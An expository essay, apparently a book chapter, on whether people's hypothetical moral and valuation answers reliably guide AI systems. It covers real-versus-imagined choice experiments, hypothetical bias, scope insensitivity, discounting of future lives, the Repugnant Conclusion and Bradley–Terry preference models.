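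Finally, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, question whether hypothetical answers should be judged by how well they predict behaviour. Hardly anyone will ever control a runaway trolley, but everyone judges people who make hard decisions, and hypothetical answers can show which rules people endorse and how they will judge others. This point is strong for AI developers, because a member of the public who says how a hospital's system should choose between two patients is saying what she would accept from someone else, rather than predicting her own conduct in a choice she will probably never make.

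### The same choice twice

Bostyn's group has since run a similar experiment with people in place of the mice, and this time the shocks were real. In *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), 438 participants decided who should receive a painful but safe electric shock. Three people working with the researchers sat in a room with electrodes on their wrists, and two of them would receive a shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. A later version of the paper, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, covers 794 participants in two studies.

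Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, explains that the participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. Their answers predicted what they did, a better result for imagined scenarios than the one with the mice. The paper calls the prediction moderate, though Bostyn describes the link as "only very modest". Either way, the answers helped to predict who would choose what, but those predictions could often be wrong.

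Some participants had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder, while others could act from a distance. This made no significant difference to what they did. In imagined cases, people are usually much more reluctant to sacrifice someone at close quarters than from a distance. In the orphanage study, people judged dragging a child's photo into the path of the threat less permissible than clicking a switch, but were not detectably less likely to do it. A difference that strongly affects people's judgements may therefore have little or no effect on what they do.

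After the shocks, the participants faced the same decision again with the same three people. About a third of them switched their choice, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. According to Bostyn, the researchers could not predict someone's second choice from their first.

About two-thirds of people can repeat their choice even when the first choice is useless for predicting the second. Suppose that 80% of people choose to shock the single person each time, and that their second choice doesn't depend on their first. Then 16% would switch in one direction (0.8 × 0.2) and 16% in the other, so 32% would switch and 68% would repeat their choice.

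But people who switched may have been consistent. A participant who shocks the single person first and the pair second may be following one principle, that nobody should suffer twice while others escape. She is like Sen's guest, who takes an apple from a bowl of two but won't take the last one. An observer who recorded only how many people she shocked each time would conclude that she had contradicted herself.

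The participants' reasons varied too. Some counted shocks, and some refused to harm anyone by their own action. Others thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, and some did nothing because they preferred to leave the matter to fate. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises psychologists for labelling a choice "utilitarian" because it saves the larger number and then treating the label as evidence of how the person reasoned. Anyone who trains an AI system on choices without asking for reasons could make the same mistake. A person who leaves things to fate and one who refuses on principle to do harm would look alike in the data but want different things from an assistant.

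### Why one real choice is hard to predict

A hypothetical questionnaire can contain many dilemmas, but experiments that compare hypothetical answers with real choices usually record only one or two real choices per person. A single choice depends on a lot besides a person's values, such as whether she slept badly or misheard the instructions, so it is harder to predict even with a good questionnaire.

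Psychologists describe the problem in terms of *reliability*, the share of the differences in a measurement that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from chance. A perfectly reliable measure has a reliability of 1, and pure noise has a reliability of 0. The strength of the link between two measures is their *correlation*, which is 0 if there is no link and 1 if each predicts the other perfectly. If the accidents affecting the two measures are unrelated, then:

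observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Say that people's hypothetical views and their real tendencies have a true correlation of 0.5. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the single real choice has a reliability of 0.4, the researchers will see:

0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.28

Even if the true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would be only about 0.57, so a fairly strong link would look weak.

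The figure of 0.4 is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a single choice. The ten dilemmas in the mouse experiment had a combined reliability of 0.86. The standard formula for shortening a test implies that one of those dilemmas by itself would have had:

0.86 / (10 − 9 × 0.86) ≈ 0.38

If one real choice is about as reliable as one dilemma on paper, the mouse experiment could easily have missed a link of some importance. Bostyn and Roets calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of about 0.15. With reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.4, that corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.26, and the experiment would probably have missed a much weaker one.

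Noise in single choices explains only part of the mismatch between hypothetical answers and real choices. Students who imagined the mice also made only one choice, which should have been about as noisy, but the ratings did predict it. Noise also can't explain why the volunteers with real money kept so much more than the readers expected to keep, since random accidents would push some people's payments up and others' down. And for a developer who needs to predict one decision, the relevant figure is still 0.28, because similar accidents will affect that decision too.

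Averaging many choices makes conduct more predictable. By the same kind of formula, ten separate real choices with a reliability of 0.4 each would have a combined reliability of about 0.87, and the observed correlation in the example would rise from 0.28 to about 0.42. The choices have to be separate, so this would not apply to the thousands of messages that Ruth shared with a single tap.

### What people say they would pay

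Economists have compared imagined and real choices far more often than moral psychologists have, because money is easy to hand over. *Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would choose or pay and what they do when the choice is real. For payments, economists usually express it as a ratio:

hypothetical bias = average amount people say they would pay / average amount they really pay

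A ratio of 1 means the average hypothetical and real amounts are equal. If people say they would pay £13.50 for a coffee pot but actually pay £10, the ratio is 1.35. In the first experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, people who read about the choice said they would spend an average of £18.47 of their £20 on protecting the other person, while volunteers who faced it spent £7.48, a ratio of about 2.5.

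James Murphy and colleagues collected 83 such ratios in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005). They used only studies that asked for real and hypothetical payments in the same way, which avoids the problem with the shock experiment. The median was 1.35, so in half of the comparisons people overstated their payments by 35% or less. Economists had widely believed that people overstate by a factor of two or three.

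The mean ratio was 2.60, much higher than the median, because a few of the ratios were enormous. If hardly anyone pays when the money is real, the denominator is close to zero, and even modest hypothetical offers produce a huge ratio. Anyone who quotes a single figure for hypothetical bias should therefore say whether it is a mean or a median.

Ordinary purchases seem to produce less exaggeration. In *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (2020), Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by about 21% on average. People know roughly what they spend on shampoo or headphones, and few would feel virtuous for saying they would spend more. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that the bias is larger for public goods, such as a protected forest, where a generous answer may also express approval.

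Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that indirect methods, which infer a price from people's choices between products, inflated prices more than asking for a price outright. Many researchers had expected the opposite. Zou's prices for privacy came from an indirect method, so they may well be too high. But Murphy and colleagues found that questions involving a choice produced less bias than other kinds, so we can't tell from the form of the question alone how much to subtract.

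All of these figures come from things that researchers could sell or arrange real payments for. Surveys matter most where researchers can't check the answers against real payments, as with clean air or the conduct of an AI system not yet built. If people exaggerate more about unfamiliar things and things they feel proud to support, the published ratios will be too low for these cases.

### Whether a fixed correction could work

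Exaggeration is hard to correct by dividing every answer by the same number, because the amount varies, even when the questions are about money. If people in a survey say they would pay £27 a year for some protection, dividing by Murphy's median ratio gives £20, while dividing by the average gives about £10.40. Moral choices are even harder to correct for, because hypothetical answers don't always differ from real choices in the same direction.

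| Study | What people chose | Imagined | Real | Imagined ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeldmanHall and colleagues | To spend money, out of £20, on protecting a stranger | £18.47 | £7.48 | 2.5 |
| Bostyn and colleagues | To shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% | 0.8 |
| Colman and colleagues, British participants | To take one child's meal to save five children's meals | 91% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Colman and colleagues, Chinese participants | The same | 73% | 49% | 1.5 |

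The ratio also depends on which option a researcher counts. In the mouse experiment it is 0.8 for pressing the button but 2.1 for not pressing it (34% against 16%), and neither ratio is more correct. Multiplying or dividing percentages by a fixed number can also easily produce impossible values above 100%.

No single explanation fits every row. People were more selfish in reality when they could keep the money, but there was no money to keep in the other experiments. They were more willing in reality than in hypothetical answers to harm one for the sake of several when the victims were mice, and less willing when the victims were children. Hanson might say that imagined answers show people at their most admirable, and Bostyn and colleagues mention showing off as one possible explanation for their result. Refusing to hurt a mouse may look good, and so may saving five children's meals. But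 if wanting to look good can favour sacrificing the one in one experiment and sparing the one in another, a developer can't use the theory to decide which way to correct an untested answer.

Correcting hypothetical answers is more likely to work within a narrow class of questions. A firm that has asked thousands of people what they would pay for a subscription, and later seen what they paid, can estimate the ratio between the two for its next subscription. It would need new evidence to apply that ratio to donations, and no such evidence would be available for kidneys. Researchers have also developed ways of asking questions that reduce the bias, which may be safer than correcting for it afterwards.

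Some comparisons between hypothetical answers hold even if nobody knows how much to correct each answer. In Zou's survey, people valued keeping out human reviewers nearly four times as much as keeping their conversations out of training. If people exaggerated both values by the same factor, the ratio would still be right, although both values would be too high. The ratio would be wrong if people exaggerated one value more because it is more embarrassing to disregard.

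### Whether the real choice is the better guide

The discussion so far uses real choices as the standard for judging imagined answers. That is obviously right for predicting what people will do, but whether it is right for learning what they value depends on how the real situation affected them.

The volunteers who kept £12.52 had the prospect of £200, and few people would want an assistant to learn from this that they don't mind hurting strangers. But 15 people kept about as much when all the money was imaginary, so temptation by real money can't explain their choices. This weakens the case for preferring the readers' answers under the earlier rule of thumb, which gives little weight to actions done only out of temptation. The 15 may have noticed something that the readers missed, for example that the sample shock was only mildly unpleasant. The volunteers who felt it rated the pain at 3.25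 out of 10, although the sample was weak and the shocks they went on to allow could be stronger.

The students with the mice had no money to gain, but they were quite distressed and had 20 seconds to choose while a stranger watched. Rawls would not have counted their choices as considered judgements. Someone in those conditions might press the button because doing something feels better than doing nothing. Real consequences give people a reason to take a choice seriously, but the pressure can also stop them from thinking.

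Real payments can also misrepresent what people value. Suppose a village is collecting money to clean up its river. A woman who cares deeply about the river may give nothing because she expects her neighbours to pay and will enjoy the clean water anyway. Giving nothing understates what the river is worth to her, even if her answer to a survey might have exaggerated it. A man with little money may also give less than a richer neighbour who rarely visits the river.

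The second round of shocks in Bostyn's later study makes a better case for studying real choices, because it revealed a moral consideration that the usual one-off trolley problem leaves out. Many participants who had watched someone suffer thought it unfair that the same person should suffer again. A scenario writer could now include this by asking what people would do if the single person had already received a shock, so real choices can improve a questionnaire without replacing it.

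The mouse experiment also gave some support to the imagined answers. The students who had disapproved of sacrificing one for several mostly pressed the button like everyone else, but with more doubt and discomfort, so their earlier ratings predicted their unease better than their actions. Doubt is not the same as regret, and Bostyn and colleagues asked about it minutes after a stressful experience, before the students had time to reflect. Still, a developer who wants to know what people will endorse, as well as what they will do, has some reason to keep the ratings.

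## Judgements about very large numbers and distant lives

The experiments with real choices had only a few victims each, such as six mice or six children. Decisions about pollution or population can affect millions of people, many of them not yet born, and no researcher can stage such a decision. Nearly all the evidence about how people value very large numbers of lives therefore comes from asking them, and their answers often hardly change with the number of lives at stake.

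### What 200,000 birds are worth

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people in Atlanta shopping malls what they would pay to prevent birds from dying in oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds were dying, another read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. According to Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, the three groups offered $80, $78 and $88 on average, with a median of $25 in each group.

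Giving nearly the same value to very different quantities of the same good is called *scope insensitivity*. To see how extreme it was here, suppose that value grows as the number of birds raised to some power *a*:

value = constant × (number of birds)^*a*

If *a* is 1, twice as many birds are worth twice as much, and if *a* is 0, the number makes no difference. Between the smallest and largest groups, the number of birds rose by a factor of 100 and the average payment by a factor of 1.1, so:

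100^*a* = 88 / 80 = 1.1

*a* = ln 1.1 / ln 100 ≈ 0.02

An AI system that took these answers at face value would judge an accident to be only 10% worse if it killed 100 times as many birds.

Nobody in the study contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one number. A woman who offered $80 for 2,000 birds might have offered far more for 200,000 if she had seen both figures. Carson reports that when researchers ask the same people about several quantities, they almost always offer more money for larger ones. This can't be explained entirely by a wish to look consistent, as critics suggest it may be. In a survey about Mono Lake in California, people put a high value on a first rise in the water level and a higher value on a second, but hardly any on a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's mineral towers.

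The description of the birds may also have obscured how much the numbers differed between groups. Besides the number, people read that the birds made up "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. If 200,000 birds were about 2%, the population was about 10 million, and the two smaller numbers were about 0.02% and 0.2% of it. Anyone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen little difference between those two.

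A few very large answers can also distort the averages. David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people, who thought aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122, so people seemed to value 20,000 birds less than 2,000. When Carson removed the two largest answers, the averages became $54, $62 and $88, which at least rise with the number of birds.

### When people pay more for more

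Carson, an economist who has designed many such surveys, accepts that some show scope insensitivity but denies that it is inevitable. A *scope test* checks whether people offer more for a larger amount of a good, usually by asking separate groups about different amounts. Carson lists over 30 studies in which people offered more for the larger amount. He blames most of the failed tests on small samples, poor descriptions and hurried interviews by telephone or in shopping malls.

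*Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001) counts Carson's evidence differently, as 22 studies of which four failed and two gave mixed results. It compares this record to dropping rocks and having one in five land on the ceiling, which would make us question gravity. The comparison is a little unfair, since survey results are noisier than those of physical experiments, but a developer who can run only one survey should worry about a failure rate like that.

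The result can also depend on the statistical method. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) reran 52 comparisons between groups from published surveys, including nine scope tests. The share of comparisons showing a statistically significant difference was 73% with one method of estimating the payments and 37% with another. With the second method, five of the nine scope tests showed no significant difference. Whitehead and colleagues warn against judging such surveys by these figures, because better models might find more differences in the same data.

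A survey may pass a scope test and still not be sensitive enough to be useful. The test shows only that people would pay more for a larger quantity, and with a big enough sample, an *a* of 0.05 could pass. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) describes recent work that looks instead at *scope elasticity*, the percentage change in payment for each 1% change in quantity, which is *a* in the formula above. Some economists have suggested 0.2 or 0.5 as the minimum adequate value. At 0.2, people would pay about 2.5 times as much for 100 times the quantity, and at 0.5 they would pay ten times as much.

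The table applies the formula to Carson's figures for three studies that critics often cite as evidence of insensitivity. The last is a survey by Peter Diamond and colleagues about protecting wilderness, in which one group valued a single area and another valued all 57.

| What people valued | Increase in quantity | Increase in average payment | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Atlanta malls | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
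| Birds, thinking aloud, all answers | 100 times | 1.4 times | 0.08 |
| Birds, thinking aloud, without the two largest answers | 100 times | 1.6 times | 0.11 |
| One wilderness area or all 57 | about 10 times the land | 2.8 times | 0.44 |

The wilderness survey's results are much better than its reputation suggests, and people may find it easier to distinguish one area from all of them than 2,000 birds from 200,000. The famous figure of 0.02 is the lowest in the table, so it's a poor guide to what a careful survey would find. But in all these studies, the amount people paid rose much less than proportionally with the quantity.

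### Reasons for a flat answer

Lopes and Kipperberg collect 13 explanations for scope insensitivity, the tendency to give similar answers about different quantities, and several of them involve no error by the people answering.

One explanation is diminishing value. People in a survey about giant pandas would pay 72 cents a hectare for the first five hectares of land, but almost nothing for an extra hectare once there were 200. That makes sense if pandas need only so much room. Diminishing value explains the bird answers less well. It should depend on the total number of birds, and with about 10 million, the population is nearly the same size whether the ponds kill 2,000 or 200,000. Yet the average answers imply that the first 2,000 birds are worth $80 and the next 198,000 are worth $8.

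Limited budgets are another explanation. Most of a household's money already goes to expenses such as rent, so little may remain for good causes. Someone with $25 to spare can't offer $250 for ten times as many birds. Or she may consider $25 her fair share of protecting wildlife, however many birds are at risk, and expect other people to contribute the rest.

Respondents may also doubt that a large programme will work. In a Kentucky survey, people valued a plan to preserve all the state's horse farms less than one to preserve 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe in the larger plan. Sometimes people actually prefer the smaller number or amount. Heberlein and colleagues asked residents of northern Wisconsin, which had about 200 wolves, to value populations of 300 and 800. Someone who likes having some wolves nearby might pay for an increase to 300 but dread having 800.

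Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed a less flattering explanation, that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction. Carson replies that economists don't need to know why someone would pay, as long as she really would. That may be good enough for deciding whether to fund a bird sanctuary, but the reason matters when an AI system has to apply the answer to a different number of birds. If the woman's $25 is a fair share or the price of feeling generous, it is some evidence of her sense of duty but almost no evidence of how much worse it is when more birds die.

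### Lives now and lives later

Surveys about future people raise a similar problem, and respondents' own beliefs about the future add another difficulty. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households. A typical question described two pollution programmes that cost the same. One would save 100 lives now and the other would save 200 lives in 25 years, but the government could afford only one. The researchers then changed the numbers and asked again.

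The median respondent treated one life now as equal to 2.3 lives in five years, six lives in 25 years or about 45 lives in 100 years. Economists express such trade-offs as an annual *discount rate*, *r*. If *N* lives saved in *T* years are worth one life saved now, then:

*N* = e^(*rT*), so *r* = ln *N* / *T*

The implied annual discount rates are about 17% over five years, 7% over 25 years and 4% over a century. They fall so steeply that an answer about one period is nearly useless for predicting an answer about another. If a system learned the five-year rate and applied it to a century, it would value one life now as much as 17 million lives in 100 years, whereas the median respondent said 45.

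The median of 45 is sensitive to small changes in the responses. When the choice was between 100 lives now and 7,000 lives in a century, 47% of people preferred to save the 100. If just three in every hundred respondents had been slightly more reluctant to wait, the median could have risen from 45 to 70. About 10% of respondents had the opposite preference and would have saved fewer lives in the future rather than more lives now, so no single rate describes these groups very well.

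Cropper and colleagues also asked respondents for their reasons. Of the Washington-area respondents who always chose to save lives now, 31% said that technological progress would help to save people later, and 15% said that the future is uncertain. Both groups may value future people as much as present ones but have doubted the question's premise that the programme would save those future lives and nothing else would. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which is closer to a real preference for the present.

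In a later study, 401 people answered questions about present and future lives in various formats. The implied value of future lives varied widely with the format, partly because some formats brought considerations such as uncertainty to mind and others obscured them. In many formats, people showed no preference for the present generation.

SoGive's *How do you value lives in the far future versus lives today?* (2019) describes a survey that asked people to imagine one button that would magically save a life today and another that would save lives in 500 years. Only 18% chose one life today over 1,000 later. Cropper and colleagues found a rate of 45 lives in 100 years to one life now, which over five centuries would make one life now worth 45^5, or about 185 million, future lives. The button question leaves less room for doubt, because people don't have to wonder whether a magic button will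 work or whether a later government will cancel it. The samples were also different, so the magic may not explain all of the gap.

A developer who wants to know how an AI system should weigh future people could therefore get almost any answer from the same public. Respondents' doubts about technology and uncertainty are best treated as predictions, which the system can check or replace with better ones. If it also discounted future lives because respondents did, it might count the same uncertainty twice.

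### How people compare whole populations

Some choices affect how many people will live as well as how well they live. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how ordinary people judge these choices. Philosophers distinguish *totalism*, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, from *averagism*, which ranks them by welfare per person.

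In one experiment, participants said which of two equally happy civilisations they would prefer to exist, on a scale from 1 (a strong preference for the smaller) to 7 (a strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference. Someone who cared only about average happiness would always pick 4. The mean rating was 5.1 for 1,000 people against 10,000, but it fell to 4.3 for 1 million against 10 million and to 3.7 for 1 billion against 10 billion. So participants wanted more happy people up to a point, and then slightly fewer. When everyone was unhappy, participants preferred the smaller population at every size, and more strongly as the numbers grew. But one group judged the happy civilisations and another judged the unhappy ones, so the second group's response to the numbers doesn't show that the first group was sensitive to them too.

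It's hard to imagine ten billion happy people without also imagining overcrowding. The researchers told participants that the civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no problems with overcrowding or resources. They excluded people who refused to accept this, but some of the remaining participants still mentioned overcrowding in their comments.

Participants also cared about averages. They preferred 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 to 6,000 people at a level of 40, although total happiness is 240,000 in both cases. Only 47% said that the totals were equal. However, those who did all the sums correctly had the same preference, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain it.

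A further experiment set the average against the total. One civilisation always had 1,000 people at level 100, the best bliss imaginable. The other was larger but less happy. Here, 1 means definitely choosing the small, happier civilisation and 7 means definitely choosing the large one:

| The larger civilisation | Total happiness, compared with the small one | Told to answer quickly | Told to think hard |
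|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at level 90 | 90 times | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 people at level 70 | 70 times | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 people at level 50 | 50 times | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 million people at level 50 | 500 times | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 billion people at level 50 | 500,000 times | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Lowering the level from 90 to 50 moved the quick answers by about two points, while multiplying the population by 10,000 moved them by only 0.2. Participants saw both populations side by side, so this study is much closer to the philosophers' cases than the bird study was, where each person saw only one number.

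Telling people to think hard made them favour the larger total more. This suggests their first reactions gave too little weight to numbers by their own standards. But the researchers had also told them that they might disagree with their gut reaction after reflection, which some people may have taken as a hint that they should. About a quarter of those who signed up misunderstood the happiness scale, for instance by taking zero to mean extreme unhappiness. The researchers excluded them, and the pattern was the same with or without them.

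### The Repugnant Conclusion

The most famous problem about population size comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The *Repugnant Conclusion* is the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have excellent lives, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Totalism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, implies this because enough tiny amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed total. Most people who hear the conclusion think it must be false.

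Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, thinks it is true, and gives a short argument that doesn't assume totalism. It compares three worlds:

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at level 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same people at level 101, and 99 million others at level 1 | 200 million |
| Z | The 100 million people of A+, all at level 3 | 300 million |

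A+ seems better than A, because the original people are happier and the new ones have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because its total and average welfare are higher and everyone has an equal share. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z must be better than A. With bigger numbers, the same steps lead to Parfit's conclusion.

To avoid this conclusion, someone has to reject one of the steps, and each rejection has its own unwelcome results. Ranking worlds by average welfare, for example, blocks the move from A to A+. But it also implies that adding a few miserable people to a happy world can be better than adding many slightly happy people, because the larger group can lower the average more. Some of Caviola and colleagues' participants made a similarly strange judgement in line with averages. They thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if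 the newcomers suffered a little less than everyone else.

A person working towards reflective equilibrium therefore has to give up something that seems obvious. Huemer thinks it should be the sense that Z is worse than A, for several reasons. Readers may be asking themselves which world they would rather live in, which ignores how many people live in each. They may also imagine a life barely worth living as worse than it is. And people are bad at seeing how small amounts add up. Most people would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, if it could be folded in half 50 times, would end up less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick.

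### Scepticism about large numbers

Huemer's remaining reason is that nobody can imagine the populations involved. He tells a joke about an astronomer who says in a lecture that the sun will burn out in five billion years. A man in the audience panics, then calms down when the astronomer repeats the figure, because he thought she had said five *million*. The two numbers feel much the same to most of us, although one is a thousand times the other. When we compare A with Z, our feelings depend on how well people live in each world but hardly on how many people there are, even though Z's only advantage is its larger population.

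The philosopher John Broome goes further and says of tens of billions of people that "these numbers are beyond intuition". *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases* (Jacobsson 2019) describes his comparison with bridges. Everyday intuition may be good enough for laying a plank across a stream, but people who want to cross a broad river should rely on engineering theory. Broome thinks we should likewise rely on moral theory when the numbers are very large. But engineers can test their theories by seeing whether bridges stay up, while moral theorists usually test theirs against judgements about cases. If Broome is right, nearly all the judgements they can trust are about small numbers.

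Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, sets out this *large number scepticism* using a simpler example. *Hangnails for Torture* is the claim that for any excruciating torture lasting at least two years, there is some number of mildly annoying hangnail pains that would be worse, even if each lasts a minute and each happens to a different person. Many people feel sure that this is false and that no number of hangnails could be worse. The sceptic argues:

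1. We cannot properly imagine very large numbers.
2. To have reliable intuitions about Hangnails for Torture, we must properly imagine very large numbers.
3. So we cannot have reliable intuitions about it.

The sceptic accepts some judgements about large numbers. Seven billion hangnail pains are obviously worse than 100,000, and we know that without picturing either, because more of the same pain is worse. That principle doesn't help with the torture, which is more intense than the hangnail pains but outnumbered by them. A year contains about 525,000 minutes, so a billion years of hangnail pain is over 500 trillion minutes. Someone who tries to imagine this may manage only a few hundred years and compare that with the torture instead.

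### Working up from smaller numbers

Pummer accepts the first premise for the sake of argument. He thinks we can still work out how the case would seem to us if we could imagine the numbers, by starting with numbers we can imagine:

1. Suppose that if we could imagine any number of hangnail pains, we would judge some number of them worse than two years of torture.
2. Then we should become less confident that the torture is worse as we imagine more and more hangnail pains, because we would be getting closer to that number.
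3. But we don't become less confident. The torture seems just as clearly worse than 128 years of hangnail pains as it does than eight years of them.
4. So even with perfect imaginations, we would judge the torture worse than any number of hangnail pains.
5. The sceptic's only complaint was that we can't imagine the numbers. If we would make the same judgement without that handicap, we have a reason to believe it.

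Some readers will say that they do lose a little confidence as the hangnails multiply. Pummer suggests that they may be noticing something else, that the hangnails get worse in total, which doesn't mean that they ever get as bad as the torture. It is easy to write down a rule that works like this. Let the badness of *n* hangnail pains be:

*n* / (*n* + 1,000,000)

and let the badness of the torture be 2. Every extra hangnail makes things worse, but the hangnails never add up to more than 1. Pummer also limits his conclusion to people whose confidence really does stay the same. He doesn't claim that the others are mistaken.

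The second step is open to doubt, as Huemer's example of folding a sheet of paper shows. After one fold, anyone would be certain that the paper was thinner than a house is tall, and they would be just as certain after seven, when it was about an eighth of an inch thick. After 19 folds, it would be about 44 feet thick. So we can be steadily confident about the numbers we can imagine and still be wrong about the ones we can't. Pummer could answer that paper and houses share a scale of length, while torture and hangnails may share no scale on which enough of one outweighs the other. But whether they share such a scale is what's in dispute, and the argument was supposed to give us a reason to believe they don't.

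Pummer considers a rival argument for the opposite answer. It may seem that 10,000 hangnail pains, about a week's worth, are worse than one second of torture. If so, 20,000 should be worse than two seconds, 30,000 worse than three seconds, and so on. Two years is about 63 million seconds, so at this rate about 631 billion hangnail pains, or 1.2 million years of them, would be worse than two years of torture.

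His answer is that many people lose confidence along the way. They may accept the trade for a few seconds of torture but not for minutes, hours or days, and they stop accepting it long before the numbers become too large to imagine. This seems to describe accurately how many people react. There is also a good reason to react this way. An hour of torture may be much more than 3,600 times as bad as a second, because the victim has time to despair.

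Huemer uses a similar method on pleasure, with a result that supports his view. Some philosophers think that no amount of mild pleasure could be as good as 50 years of ecstasy. Huemer shortens the ecstasy to one second, and then 1,000 years of mild pleasure seems better. He takes this as a sign that the original judgement came from our difficulty in grasping very long periods. But making a case smaller to help us imagine it can also change the case. The result could equally show that a second of ecstasy is too short to contain whatever makes 50 years of it so valuable.

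*Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) argues that some examples of the conclusion don't seem repugnant at all, so the repugnance of others can't be evidence against the general claim. This defends the conclusion without attributing its apparent repugnance to large numbers. If this is right, the details of the example matter more than the size of the population.

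### From birds to hangnails

Sceptics can also appeal to psychology, since the bird study seems to show the numbness they describe. In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) finds the case for scepticism unconvincing. He responds to Broome and Huemer, and to more empirical arguments by Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton. He also considers what follows from scope insensitivity in willingness-to-pay surveys and from people's diminishing sensitivity to the number of lives lost or saved.

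Those findings come from cases very different from the philosophers'. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that studies of scope neglect vary the number of victims of the same harm, and don't ask anyone to weigh a great many mild harms against one extreme harm. Almost everyone agrees that more victims of the same harm are worse, so we can criticise answers that stay flat as the number of victims rises. We have no principle of that kind for how many hangnails equal a torture, so we can't show that someone is wrong to say that no number does.

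A person who offers $25 to save any number of birds may be thinking about her bank balance or her fair share. Neither is relevant when she judges which of two worlds is better, so whatever keeps her payment the same may not affect her view of the Repugnant Conclusion.

The surveys are still indirectly relevant. Suppose two people read about worlds A and Z. One thinks numbers matter enormously, and the other thinks only the quality of life matters. If neither can feel the difference between a million people and a hundred million, both may recoil from Z, and a researcher couldn't tell from their reactions which view each holds. This would weaken the reaction as evidence against the Repugnant Conclusion, but it wouldn't support the conclusion. Sceptics who also claim that we would accept the conclusion if we could imagine the numbers need a separate argument, such as Huemer's three worlds.

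Caviola and colleagues' results help to separate what people value from what they can't imagine. Their participants preferred 1,000 people in perfect bliss to 100,000 people who were half as happy. A crowd of 100,000 would roughly fill a big football stadium, and Pummer reasonably suggests that some fans have a decent grasp of a crowd that size. So inability to imagine large numbers is probably not the main reason for this preference, and a developer could treat the preference as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that these people care about how well each person lives and not only about total happiness. The developer should be much more cautious about the tiny change in their answers when the 100,000 became a billion. They may have thought the extra people made almost no difference, or they may have pictured the same crowd both times.

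## How stable the answers are that AI systems are trained on

People can imagine two kidney patients much more easily than a billion people, so their answers about the patients should be more stable. Researchers who train AI systems on such answers can rarely check this, because they usually ask each person each question only once. When researchers have repeated the questions a few days later, people have nearly always given the same answer in easy cases but have often changed it in hard ones.

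### From a choice to a weight

To turn dilemmas into training data, a researcher describes each option by a list of features and has people choose between two options at a time. For kidney patients, the features might be the years of life each would gain from a transplant and the number of people who depend on them. The researcher then looks for a weight for each feature that fits the choices. A standard formula for this, the *Bradley–Terry model*, is:

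ln(P(A) / P(B)) = *w*₁ × (years A gains − years B gains) + *w*₂ × (A's dependents − B's dependents)

Here P(A) is the probability that the person chooses patient A. Software tries different weights and keeps those that make the person's actual choices most probable.

Suppose the weights for one woman come out at 0.1 per year of life and 0.5 per dependent, so that one dependent counts as much as five years. She now has to choose between patient A, who would gain 15 years and has no dependents, and patient B, who would gain 10 years and has two. The model predicts:

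ln(P(A) / P(B)) = 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38

She will probably choose B, but the model gives her a 38% chance of choosing A.

The best-known collection of choices like these comes from the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars. In each session, visitors saw 13 accidents in which a car could stay on course or swerve, and they clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories to estimate the importance of nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and whether they were crossing the road legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old, so visitors choosing between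 the two spared the young about three times in four.

Awad and colleagues did not think governments had to follow these results. A German ethics commission had ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age, and the researchers said policymakers who adopt such a rule should be ready to explain away the public's preference. Keswani and colleagues cite the Moral Machine as an example of asking people only once. Its millions of answers gave a very precise average preference, but they don't show whether any particular visitor would have chosen the same outcome a week later.

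### Other people's cars

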